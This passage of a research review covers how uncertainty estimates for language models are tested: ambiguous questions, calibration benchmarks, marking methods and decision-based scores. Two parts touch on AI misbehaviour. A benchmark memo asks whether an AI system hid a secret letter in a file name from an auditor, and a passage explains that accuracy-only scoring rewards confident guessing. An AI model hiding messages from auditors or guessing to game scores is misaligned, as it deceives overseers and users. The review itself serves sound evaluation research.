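| Which suit ranks highest in bridge? | Three of each suit | 1.39 | The three that name spades |
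| Which suit is trumps? | Spades, twelve times | 0 | Depends on the game |

The first question has four equally valid answers, so the samples vary and the score suggests ignorance. On the second, the model is actually guessing, and it gets the same score. The third question is unclear, but the model interprets it as being about the game of Spades every time, so it looks certain. Token probabilities have the same problem. If a model divides its probability equally among four valid answers, each gets 0.25, just as it would if the model were guessing among four answers.

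Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why single-answer benchmarks hide this problem. They split total uncertainty into two parts:

CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

Here p\* is the true distribution of answers, p is the model's distribution, and CE is the cross-entropy between them. H(p\*), the entropy of the true distribution, is the aleatoric part. KL(p\* ‖ p), which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, is the epistemic part. For the bridge question, the true distribution puts all its probability on spades, so the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is −ln 0.25 = 1.39. When the model is asked to name any suit, the aleatoric part is 1.39 and the epistemic part is 0, because the model's distribution matches the true one. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only that distribution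 can distinguish them.

When every question has one right answer, aleatoric uncertainty is always 0. High entropy then proves that the model doesn't know the answer, because if it gives no answer a probability above 0.25, it can't give the right answer a higher probability either. Low entropy is weaker evidence that the model does know, because it can be sure of a wrong answer, but this must be rare if the model performs well on average. The good results of agreement-based methods on trivia therefore come partly from the choice of trivia as the test.

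Ensembles, which compare the predictions of several models, have the same difficulty. If the request is to name any suit of cards and each of four models puts all its probability on a different suit, their disagreement is as large as it can be. The standard formula counts all of it as epistemic uncertainty, even though the models' average prediction exactly matches the true distribution.

### Experiments with several right answers

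In an early study, *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) compared five UQ methods on single-answer questions and on 2,042 questions that each require more than one answer, such as a request for all the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. When they used the highest first-token probability as the score, AUROC on general knowledge fell from 0.82 for single-answer questions to 0.70 for multi-answer ones with Llama 3 8B, and from 0.73 to 0.65 with Qwen 1.5 7B. When they used first-token entropy with Mistral 7B, AUROC was 0.69 for both types of question. Agreement between sampled responses also remained a reliable sign of correctness on multi-answer questions.

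These results are milder than later ones, probably because the model had to list all the answers rather than choose one, so a model that knew the full list could give it every time. The comparison is also imperfect because the single-answer questions came from different datasets, and a drop in AUROC could partly reflect harder topics. Yang and colleagues created about half the items by bundling 5 to 15 true-or-false questions together and asking the model to pick out the true ones, which is hardly a realistic task.

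Tomov and colleagues adapted MAQA and AmbigQA so that each question asks for one answer. They estimated the true distribution of answers by counting how often each valid answer appears alongside the question's key terms in large text collections. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 cases for Elsa and 91 for Anna, giving probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. On these data, existing UQ methods did little better than chance at estimating epistemic uncertainty.

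That result is less alarming for users than it sounds. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) defends the counts as a model-independent measure of ambiguity, but they measure how often people mention an answer. A parent who wants the name of a princess would be equally happy with Elsa or Anna. Tomov and colleagues also give the example of someone asking which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. Several drugs are plausible answers, but how often each appears in text doesn't show how often it is the right choice for a patient.

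*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports a better-controlled experiment in which researchers judged whether answers were acceptable. They began with 592 questions from MAQA and had GPT-5 write three versions of each. The first version has a single right answer. For the second, any one of several answers is acceptable, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out an essential detail, for example by asking about a language spoken in "that region" instead of naming the Jammu region. Graduate students checked every version, which left 539 sets of three. Because the versions share a topic and lead to answers of similar length, differences between them are easier to interpret than in MAQA.

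The researchers tested 16 UQ methods on five models. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much accuracy improves when the most uncertain answers are discarded first. It is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect ordering. For unclear questions, they counted only a request for clarification or a refusal to answer as correct. The table gives averages over the five models for four of the methods:

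| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus unclear questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |

Semantic density measures how much of the probability lies close in meaning to the model's main answer, and sequence entropy reflects how improbable the sampled answers are on average. All 16 averages fell in each of the harder settings, and the ranking changed. Semantic density dropped from first with single-answer questions to tenth with all three versions, and verbalized confidence dropped from second to fifteenth. Sequence entropy rose from seventh to first. A developer who chose the top-ranked method on single-answer questions would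 have chosen badly for the mixture. Bronfenbrenner warned about this kind of change in pattern.

As in the card example, the uncertainty scores were too high in some cases and too low in others. Correct answers received higher uncertainty when a question had several valid answers than when it had only one. Answers to unclear questions received lower uncertainty than wrong answers to clear questions. A user who checked only low-confidence answers would therefore waste time on good answers and miss many that were based on a misreading of the question.

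Uncertainty methods had more trouble with questions that have several valid answers when the model was more knowledgeable. All 16 methods did worse on these questions for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, whereas seven improved slightly for Qwen 2.5 14B. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that a small model may have learned only one valid answer and repeat it, while a larger model has learned several and varies between them. GPT-4.1's verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.921 on single-answer questions but only 0.625 on questions with several valid answers. The first figure is imprecise because it depends on only 28 wrong answers, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

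The researchers also tested five methods that need only text on the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, and every method again did worse in every harder setting. For GPT-5.6, counting the different meanings among the sampled answers became slightly worse than discarding answers at random. The rejection ratio of verbalized confidence fell much less for GPT-5.4 (from 0.625 to 0.542 with all three versions) than for GPT-4.1 (from 0.855 to 0.320).

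The results for unclear questions are harder to apply to real conversations. Three of the five main models never asked for clarification, and the highest rate was 3.5%. But the prompt called for a one-sentence answer and included the instruction "Provide only the answer", which discouraged questions. The annotators also made sure that no reading was much more likely than the others. In practice, one reading often is more likely, and assuming it can be sensible. The tenant's question would also be unclear in a different way. She might not say where she lives because she doesn't know that the rules depend on it, and her question would have no obvious sign of a missing fact, such as the phrase "that region".

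### Tests with known probabilities

To test confidence about unsettled outcomes, researchers need to know how often each outcome occurs. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) uses US census data for this. Its software, FolkTexts, turns a person's survey answers into a short description. In the main task, the model is given ten facts, such as age, sex and place of birth, and estimates the probability that the person earned more than $50,000 in a year. The test set of 160,000 people was large enough to check whether about 60% of those given a score of 0.6 had earned above that amount.

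They tested 17 models, including base models, trained only to continue text, and instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests. On multiple-choice questions, the base models gave scores near 0.5 and were generally underconfident. The instruction-tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1 and were overconfident. Llama 3 70B, for example, was underconfident by 0.07 on average before instruction tuning and overconfident by 0.22 afterward. Its AUROC was 0.86 in both cases, so the tuning changed the probabilities without improving the ranking.

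Calibration also depended on how the researchers asked for a score. When they asked for a numerical probability, the ECE of GPT-4o mini fell from 0.24 to 0.05. Most other instruction-tuned models also improved, with a small drop in AUROC. The multiple-choice format common in benchmarks can therefore understate how well a chatbot would express this kind of doubt if a user asked for a percentage.

People have no practical need for a chatbot to guess a stranger's income from their birthplace, and a lender can ask for a payslip. The task resembles a loan decision only in that people with the same recorded facts have different outcomes. Cruz and colleagues themselves warn that good calibration is little evidence of the effects of using such scores to make decisions about people.

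LifeEval is closer to a decision people face. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a person's sex and current age. Each model guessed the age at death and stated its confidence that the guess was correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers then calculated the actual probability from US life tables. For the one-year range, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models' confidence fell as the range narrowed, but not by enough.

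Models marketed as reasoning models were better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others. Their guesses were only slightly more likely to be right, with an average probability of success of 54.2% compared with 52.8%. The highest average possible for guesses based on age and sex was 56.8%. Measuring only accuracy would have hidden most of the difference between the two groups.

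Someone choosing between a lump sum and a lifelong pension needs to think about how long they may live. They also know whether they smoke and how long their parents lived, but LifeEval leaves out this information. The life tables apply one year's death rates to the rest of a person's life, so they are only a rough guide for a 25-year-old. The models may also have seen the tables during training. LifeEval is therefore a good test of whether confidence responds to difficulty, but a weaker test of retirement advice.

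A company with a 12% chance of default either defaults or doesn't, and neither result reveals the 12%. Real data can at most provide an estimate of how often an outcome occurs in a group. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by drawing its cases from an invented world. A rule determines each outcome from a set of facts, and the model receives a memo containing only some of those facts. The researchers can then calculate the exact probability of the outcome given the memo.

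In one memo, for example, an auditor wants to know whether an AI system has hidden a secret letter in a file name. The memo says only that the secret is one of the eight letters from a to h, and the letter at the relevant position is h. If the system hid the secret there, the letter was certain to fall in that range. If it didn't, a random letter had an 8 in 26 chance of doing so. Both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that the system hid the secret is 1 / (1 + 8/26), or 0.765.

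The other two worlds concern whether a conference will accept a paper and whether a company will default on its debts. Dai and colleagues tested eight generative language models and eight decision models, which are designed for such judgements. Each model received 25 example memos with their outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities for peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the remaining two worlds. More examples didn't always help. For peer review, the average error of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50, where 0 is perfect.

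The credit memos in ProbabilityBench describe a real type of decision, since lenders must judge whether companies will default. But the companies are fictional, the text comes from fixed templates, and the researchers chose the rule for default. A model that understood real credit markets well could score badly if those markets work differently from the invented one. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out probabilities in an unfamiliar setting, but a bank would still need to test the model on its own past loans.

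### When the questions or the users change

The audit included 19 papers on supervised UQ methods, which learn something from graded answers. Only 10 of them tested the method under distribution shift. A common supervised method learns a calibration map, a rule that converts the model's original confidence into a corrected figure. In the first section's invented example, answers with a confidence of 0.9 were right 75% of the time, so a map fitted to those questions would change 0.9 to 0.75. The next table applies that map to two other invented sets of questions:

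| Questions | Share right at 0.9 | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original general-knowledge set | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Local tenancy rules | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| School science | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The correction improves calibration on tenancy rules but leaves the model badly overconfident. It worsens calibration on school science because the model was already slightly underconfident there.

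Michael and colleagues found this kind of reversal in practice. Except for one small model, the models they tested were underconfident on science questions and reading passages but tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles. In LifeEval, a crude correction that adds 11.5 percentage points to confidence would remove the average error for the 20-year range, but the same correction would increase the gap between confidence and actual probability for the one-year range from 24.6 points to 36.1.

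A map can also fail for some users while working well on average. Two of the models that Cruz and colleagues tested gave Black people lower scores than Asian people with the same actual probability of a high income. The average difference was 0.17 for the worse of the two. A single map for the whole population would leave that difference in place. The other models showed smaller differences, and some base models erred in the opposite direction. The best-calibrated model also varied from task to task, so a developer can't assume that a good result on one task will hold for another.

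Language could have a similar effect. If a model's 90%-confidence answers are correct less often in Urdu than in English, a map fitted to English answers will make its Urdu answers look too reliable. The experiments in *Why Don't You Know?* used only English factual questions, so they can't show whether its ranking of methods holds in other languages. Wording matters as well, and Devic and colleagues cite research showing that the length and complexity of queries to conversational search systems vary with users' age. Randomly splitting one benchmark into training and test questions doesn't reveal any of these problems, because both sets come from the same source.

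Devic and colleagues describe a hospital system from the software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It performed poorly in use, partly because of distribution shift. Because of how hospitals had introduced it, staff came to trust it so little that they tried to keep it out of their decisions. A chatbot's confidence score could lose users' trust in the same way, although the Epic system was not a language model.

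A change in the mix of questions can also break the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction. Suppose a tenancy service sets its cut-off for 90% coverage. Eighty per cent of its questions are about deposits, for which the answer sets contain a correct answer 95% of the time. The rest are about evictions, for which the figure is only 70%. Average coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, although tenants asking about evictions get less. If rents rise and eviction questions grow to 60% of the total, average coverage falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. With the same model and cut-off, the answer sets now lack a correct answer twice as often as the service claims.

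### Is one total score enough?

The cause of the uncertainty may not matter to a user. A tenant deciding whether to pay for a hearing wants to know her chance of winning, and 60% has the same financial implications whether the uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance or an unpredictable arbitrator. A bank that must accept or refuse a loan today can also use a single well-calibrated probability.

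This argument works when the user has only two options and the score covers every source of doubt. Most current scores don't. In the card example, the model that named a valid suit every time got the same score as the one that was guessing. The tenant also has more than two options, and the best one depends on the cause:

| Cause of doubt | Tenant's case | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model doesn't know the local deadline | Look it up |
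| Unclear question | She hasn't said where she lives | Ask her |
| Several good answers | Her letter could take several forms | Pick one |
| Unsettled outcome | The arbitrator may not believe her photographs | Hedge by seeking a settlement, or accept the risk |
| Distribution shift | Nobody has tested the score on tenancy questions | Don't rely on the score |

The score might be 50% because the deadline differs between two regions and the model doesn't know which one she lives in. Asking her could bring it close to 100%. But if it is 50% because the arbitrator could rule either way, asking her questions won't help much. The score alone doesn't show whether the uncertainty is the kind she could easily clear up.

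In practice, models are poor at identifying the cause. Shi, Castellucci and colleagues report in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* that earlier attempts to detect ambiguous questions by prompting did about as well as random guessing. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) proposes generating several clarified versions of a question and comparing the answers. If the answers differ, the question was probably unclear. In the paper's tests, this method identified ambiguous questions better than the alternatives. Guessing what the user meant is less useful for producing the right answer. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), sampling possible clarifications recovered only some of the accuracy lost to omissions and ambiguity.

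A developer should therefore show the cause of doubt only when users can act on it and the system identifies it reliably. For the tenancy service, unclear questions are the best place to start, because asking where someone lives takes a few seconds and a wrong assumption could lead to them losing their home. To test the feature, the developer could remove the location from some real questions and count how often the system asks for it. The developer would also need to count how often the system asks when the question already includes the location, since a system that always asked would pass the first test.

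## How answers are marked right or wrong

A test of a UQ method compares confidence scores with correctness labels, so errors in the labels distort the test's results. If a model gives a correct answer with 90% confidence and the correctness function marks it wrong, the test counts this as overconfidence.

Suppose that a tenant asks how long her landlord has to return the deposit, and the answer key says "14 days". One model replies, "The landlord must return the deposit within 14 days of the end of the tenancy." Another replies, "30 days". The common correctness functions treat the two replies very differently:

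| Correctness function | What it checks | The 14-day sentence | "30 days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the reply is identical to the key | Wrong | Wrong |
| ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.3 | Shared words, relative to the length of both texts | 0.24, wrong | 0.50, right |
| ROUGE-L recall, cut-off 1 | Share of the key's words that the reply contains | 1.00, right | 0.50, wrong |
| Embedding similarity | Closeness of two lists of numbers that represent the texts | Depends on the cut-off | Depends on the cut-off |
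| Language model as judge | Whatever its prompt asks for | Right, if the prompt allows added detail | Wrong |
| Human rater | Whatever the instructions ask for | Right | Wrong |

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them, and counts the words in it. The F1 version doubles this count and divides it by the total number of words in both texts. The correct reply, a sentence of 15 words, shares two with the key and scores 4/17, or 0.24. The wrong reply, "30 days", shares one word and scores 2/4, or 0.50. With a cut-off of 0.3, a common choice in UQ research, the program rejects the correct reply and accepts the wrong one.

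### Errors that depend on length

Random marking errors do limited harm to comparisons between methods. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if a marker flips each label with probability p, an AUROC of A becomes A(1 − 2p) + p. This formula is exact when half of the answers are right. If one label in ten is wrong, methods with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 score 0.74 and 0.66, so both scores fall but the ranking stays the same.

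Marking errors do more harm when they depend on something that also affects the confidence score, such as answer length. The next table shows eight invented answers to questions with one-word keys. Every correct answer contains the key, and the marker is ROUGE-L F1 with a cut-off of 0.3.

| Words in answer | Truth | ROUGE-L F1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Right | 0.67 | Right |
| 3 | Wrong | 0 | Wrong |
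| 4 | Wrong | 0 | Wrong |
| 5 | Right | 0.33 | Right |
| 12 | Right | 0.15 | Wrong |
| 13 | Wrong | 0 | Wrong |
| 14 | Wrong | 0 | Wrong |
| 15 | Right | 0.13 | Wrong |

Suppose the confidence score depends only on length, and shorter answers score higher. The product of token probabilities behaves this way if all tokens are equally probable. The right answer is shorter in 8 of the 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the true AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. But only two answers are marked right, and six are marked wrong. The answer marked right is shorter in 10 of those 12 pairs, so the measured AUROC is 0.83.

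A perfect confidence score, which gives 0.9 to the four correct answers and 0.1 to the others, would also get 0.83, because the two long correct answers count as confident errors. A confidence score that rose with length would get 0.17, although it is no worse than the one that falls with length. The shared dependence on length can therefore inflate or deflate a result.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in practice. The researchers applied eight UQ methods and seven correctness functions to answers from four models with about 7 billion parameters each. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and SimpleQA, and the models had to answer in one brief but complete sentence. Many of the uncertainty scores were correlated with answer length. Length itself, used as an uncertainty score, was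 competitive with real methods under word overlap and embedding similarity, but came last when language models marked the answers. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity (which adjusts that probability for length) and trained probes also changed greatly depending on the correctness function.

Four people rated each of 450 answers to test which marking methods could be trusted. The language model judges agreed best with these ratings, followed by ROUGE-L recall, which doesn't depend on the length of the reply. However, recall gives full marks to a reply that lists several wrong answers along with the right one. Agreement for ROUGE-L F1 and one of the embedding measures depended heavily on the cut-off, and the best cut-off varied between datasets. The raters were told to ignore their own knowledge and judge only whether a reply meant the same as the answer key, so their ratings can't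 be used to find mistakes in the key.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a similar comparison for methods that detect hallucinations, or fluent but false statements. On Mistral 7B's answers to NQ-Open, the AUROC of perplexity was 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o mini. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower number. Dividing by the higher number, as is usual, gives 31%. The effect of switching labels also varied by model. For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity's average AUROC over three datasets rose slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725. In another experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times. With ROUGE-L labels, this raised AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964, although the facts in the answers had not changed.

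Three people also rated 200 of the answers. Their ratings agreed more closely with the judge's (0.72) than with ROUGE-L's (0.14). The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample.

The two studies differ on whether length is a useful signal in its own right. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the average length of ten sampled answers did almost as well as semantic entropy for Mistral (AUROC 0.713 versus 0.732), even though a language model did the marking. Wrong answers may really be longer when a model is free to elaborate, and Santilli and colleagues' one-sentence rule left less room for that. The judge may also have been too strict with long answers.

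### Judges and their instructions

Some judges reject answers for containing extra detail. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had a person label 900 answers from three small models and then tested seven language model judges on them. In one prompt, they told the judge to reject any answer with a claim that the answer key did not support. In another, they told it to reject only answers with contradictions or false claims. Of the 147 Mistral 7B answers that the annotator had accepted, GPT-5.4 marked 144 wrong with the first prompt and 40 with the second. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, marking 28 wrong with the first and 24 with the second.

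When the researchers removed the added detail from answers, the share of correct answers that the stricter prompt rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Replacing ROUGE-L with a judge may therefore bring back the length problem, because a longer answer contains more details that aren't in the answer key. Even with the better prompt, the highest agreement between a judge and the annotator was 0.78, compared with 0.81 between the annotator and a second person, where 1 is perfect agreement.

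Developers can make a UQ method look better by choosing how answers are marked. Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favourable correctness function for each method and counted how often the method ranked in the top three. For a simple score based on the least probable token in the answer, the share of top-three rankings rose from 12.5% to 50%. They recommend calculating AUROC separately with several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC could reach 0.04, which is as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share, so developers still need some human labels to check the judges against.

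### What counts as an error for the user

Even an accurate label may not measure what matters to the user. Suppose that a reply about the tenant's deposit makes ten claims and only the deadline for a complaint is wrong. If one false claim makes a reply wrong, this reply gets the same label as one that is wrong throughout. If the label is the share of correct claims, the reply gets 0.9. A reply that left out the deadline would get 1.0, even though the tenant could still miss the deadline and lose her money.

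Marking by claim means splitting a reply into short claims and checking each one. Valjakka and colleagues describe an evaluation in which GPT-4 split generated biographies into claims and researchers marked each claim by hand. This tests whether a confidence score picks out the doubtful claim in a long reply. Confidence in a single claim also differs from confidence in the whole reply. If each of ten claims has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that the whole reply is right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Both figures would be well calibrated, but a reader who saw only one could easily misread it.

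Splitting a reply into claims doesn't settle whether a true claim that is missing from the answer key counts as an error. It also doesn't detect omissions, or claims that are individually true but misleading together, such as a rule stated without its main exception. Above all, it gives every error the same weight. A wrong deadline and a misspelt street name each count as one false claim, although only the wrong deadline is likely to lose the tenant her deposit.

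Summaries need a different standard because readers expect them to contain only what the document supports. A judge can therefore reasonably reject a true statement that the document doesn't contain. UQ researchers rarely test scores against this standard. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 tested scores against correctness and only 11 against support from the supplied text.

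A program can be correct without resembling the reference solution, so researchers usually run code against tests. Ielanskyi and colleagues used such tests, along with writing tasks whose constraints software can check exactly. On the writing tasks, most approximate marking methods ranked UQ methods differently from the exact check, because a valid text can have nothing in common with the reference. Exact checks are more reliable, but only for what they cover, so code can pass every test and still have a security flaw.

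Refusals are also hard to mark. *The Illusion of Progress* counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, although it is usually much better for a user than a false one. A model that refuses every time also has low entropy (*Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, 2026), so this rule makes an honest refusal look like a confident error. The problem grows as models learn to decline more often.

### Agreement and correctness

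Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most UQ methods for language models are just unsupervised clustering, which groups a model's outputs without any information about which are true. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning. Graph-based methods link similar answers and estimate how many separate meanings there are. Both measure how far the model agrees with itself, so a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer can still score as confident, however accurately its answers are marked.

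Sampling methods measure how much a model's answers to the same question agree. Agreement can be evidence of correctness when a model that doesn't know the answer guesses differently each time. In *The Illusion of Progress*, when a judge labeled the answers, semantic entropy had average AUROCs of 0.76 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Agreement between samples is less useful when errors are systematic. If the deposit deadline changed after a model's training and the model can't look up the new one, every sample may give the old deadline, and taking more samples won't help. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models also make confident errors on questions they can otherwise answer correctly. In tests on Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found more of these errors when the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, was 0.5 instead of 1. This is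 partly because less randomness makes samples more alike, but it means a developer can make a model look more certain by changing a setting. Agreement can also be low when every sample is correct, because some questions have several valid answers.

One defence of these methods is that they should report what the model believes, and that a confident false belief is a fault in the model. Chen and colleagues reply that users need to know which answers are wrong, and that researchers already accept this goal when they calculate AUROC against correctness labels. This reply is convincing for a user about to act on an answer.

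The criticism applies less well to verbalized confidence. Chen and colleagues extend it to P(true), the probability a model assigns to the word "True" when given its own answer to judge. Their evidence is a plot of the model's hidden states in which high-scoring and low-scoring answers form separate groups. But the model computes the score from those hidden states, so the groups could separate even if the score perfectly predicted which answers were correct.

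Another of their results suggests that P(true) and semantic entropy measure different things. They compared the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. By their figures, only about 15% of the questions in one group were also in the other, when chance would give 10%. P(true) is the model's opinion of its own answer, so it still lacks an outside check, but it doesn't measure agreement between answers.

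Chen and colleagues propose testing UQ methods first on code and mathematics, where software can check the results, and then on longer texts, where individual claims can be checked against search engines and databases. The first step could eliminate bad methods, but a method that passes it may still do poorly on tenancy advice. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that no single method was best across question answering, code and constrained writing.

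The criticism does not apply to trained probes, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because probes learn from graded answers. *Position* calls this a small line of work, but Liang and colleagues list 69 methods that read a model's internal states, and most of these methods fit a predictor to labels. Liang and colleagues also note that such probes generalize poorly to new data. A probe also learns any errors in its labels. One trained on ROUGE-L F1 labels could learn to give long answers low confidence, and would then do well in any test marked with ROUGE-L F1.

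## Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

Accurate labels show which answers were wrong, but not whether the confidence scores would have stopped anyone from acting on those answers. That also depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining earns 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. This is at least as much as abstaining earns when p is at least L/(1 + L), the decision threshold. The threshold is 0.5 when L = 1 and 0.9 when L = 9.

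The tenant with the stained carpet can act on the model's answer at once, or first pay an adviser 20 euros to check it. For simplicity, we assume the adviser catches every mistake. If the answer has probability p of being right and acting on a wrong answer would cost her C euros, acting at once costs (1 − p)C euros on average and checking first costs 20. She should therefore act at once when p is above 1 − 20/C.

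| Loss from acting on a wrong answer | Threshold | Effect of a calibrated score that never exceeds 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 euros | 0.96 | None, because she always checks |
| 100 euros | 0.80 | She acts on answers above 0.8 and checks the rest |
| 5 euros | None | None, because she always acts |

This is the same rule as L/(1 + L). Compared with checking, acting saves her 20 euros if the answer is right and loses C − 20 if it is wrong. When C is 500 euros, L, the ratio of the loss to the saving, is 480/20, or 24, so L/(1 + L) is 24/25, or 0.96.

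The same score is useful in only one of the three cases, although the model and its answers are identical in all three. The thresholds depend on the assumptions. If the check found only 90% of mistakes, the first threshold would fall slightly, to 0.956. A tenant who couldn't pay next month's rent without the deposit might want more certainty than 0.96. The calculation also assumes that the tenant follows the rule, which people often don't.

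### What ECE and AUROC miss

Suppose 100 tenants ask questions like hers and the model answers 70 correctly, 45 of the first 50 and 25 of the other 50. The next table compares three ways of scoring these answers, assuming every tenant applies the right threshold. The last three columns give the average cost per tenant in euros, including checks.

| Confidence scores | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | 5 euros at stake | 100 euros at stake | 500 euros at stake |
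|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for the first 50, 0.5 for the rest | 0 | 0.74 | 0.170 | 1.50 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 | 1.50 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.99 for the first 50, 0.85 for the rest | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.235 | 1.50 | 30 | 35 |

The first two sets of scores both have an ECE of 0, but only the first saves anyone money. The second gives every answer 0.7, so tenants with 100 euros at stake check everything, just as they would without a score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A model that is wrong every time and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

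The first and third sets have the same AUROC because they rank the answers identically. But the inflated scores in the third set lead tenants with 100 euros at stake to act on every answer, which costs them twice as much as using the first set. They would be better off with no scores, checking everything for 20 euros.

AUROC is still informative for a developer who can correct the scores. With enough graded answers, the developer could learn to replace 0.99 with 0.9 and 0.85 with 0.5, but no correction can separate answers that all got 0.7. The corrected scores still wouldn't help a tenant with 500 euros at stake, since none exceeds 0.96. AUROC summarizes the whole ranking and doesn't show whether any answers are reliable enough for a particular decision. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), the statistician David Hand showed that, for a calibrated classifier,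 AUROC corresponds to an average of decision costs, but with an undesirable distribution of costs.

### Withholding answers

In selective prediction, the software applies the threshold for the user. Researchers usually report coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, together with the error rate among those answers. With the first set of scores above, a threshold of 0.8 gives 50% coverage and a 10% error rate, while a threshold of 0.5 gives full coverage and a 30% error rate.

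A common summary, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), combines the error rates at all levels of coverage. Like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the scores. It doesn't show which level of coverage a user should choose, because that depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

The rule of answering only above a cost-based threshold goes back to C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition in 1970. Most language model benchmarks instead score accuracy alone, which sets L to 0 and makes guessing the best policy however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three columns here follow from their percentages:

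| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.21 | −0.56 | −2.10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.16 | −0.05 | −0.46 |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5 mini, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. If mistakes carry any real penalty, GPT-5 mini is clearly better, but a system that declined every question would score 0 and beat both. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that some public leaderboards, including AA-Omniscience and FACTS, now account for abstention in their scoring.

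Different point scales can give the same threshold. Kalai and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so a model should answer when its chance of being right is above t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t, 0 and −t for the same three outcomes. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer on this scale earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The choice of scale does not change the best decision at a single threshold, but it matters when researchers average over many thresholds.

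### The Brier score as an average of decision losses

The second of these scales leads directly to the Brier score. At threshold t, a user who relies on the confidence score loses 1 − t by ignoring a right answer and t by acting on a wrong one, compared with a user who knows which answers are right. In the tenant's case, these losses are shares of the amount at stake. With 100 euros at stake and a threshold of 0.8, an unnecessary check wastes 20 euros, and acting on a wrong answer costs 80 euros more than checking would have.

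A user with threshold t acts when the confidence s is at least t. If the answer is right, the users who lose are those with thresholds above s. If it is wrong, they are those with thresholds up to s. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight, the losses are:

Right answer: ∫ₛ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − s)²/2

Wrong answer: ∫₀ˢ t dt = s²/2

In both cases the result is half the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, so the Brier score is twice the average decision loss over all thresholds. For an answer given at 0.9 confidence, the average loss is 0.005 if the answer is right and 0.405 if it is wrong. These are half the squared differences of 0.01 and 0.81 in the first section.

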